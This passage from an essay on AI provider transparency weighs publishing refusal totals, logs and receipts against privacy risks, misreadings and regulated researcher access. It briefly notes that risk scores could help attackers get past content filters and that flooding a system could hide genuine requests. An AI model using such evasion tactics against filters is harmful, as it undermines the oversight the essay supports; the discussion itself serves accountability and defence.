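Providers can object that open access helps attackers. Roots, keys and weekly totals wouldn't show anyone how to get past a filter, but risk scores might, so a receipt should give a broad category instead of a score. If an entry in the history of changes revealed a gap in a filter, the provider could reasonably fix the gap before publishing the entry.

Attackers could also distort the totals. In revision 01, Kamimura warns that someone might obscure genuine requests by flooding a system with others. A sudden rise in refusals could then come from a few outsiders. A vetted researcher with access to account pseudonyms could notice this more easily than the public.

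Individual records pose the main privacy risk. Kamimura notes that timestamps reveal when a person is active and that session identifiers link one request to another, so removing names isn't enough. Totals are much safer if they cover a whole service rather than one small firm.

People will also misread the numbers. Refusals might double because more users ask for forbidden pictures, because the filter has become stricter, or because the provider has started to count warnings as refusals. A newspaper could report any of these as a scandal. Providers could make this less likely by publishing totals under both the old and new definitions for a month after each change. Publishing figures can also correct errors, as happened when Facebook's published figures exposed the fault in its research dataset.

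A provider might offer to meet all these concerns by choosing a few trusted researchers to read the logs. Fewer people would then see private records, but the provider would be selecting the readers as well as the records. Like invited auditors, these researchers would also have a reason to be lenient.

Article 40(4) reduces this problem by giving the choice to a regulator, but the company still writes the overview of its data and can ask the regulator to narrow a request. Journalists and researchers who don't belong to a research organisation can't apply for internal data at all, which is a good reason to make the open part as large as possible. The team that found the posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki didn't have to apply to anyone, because the wiki's edit history was public.
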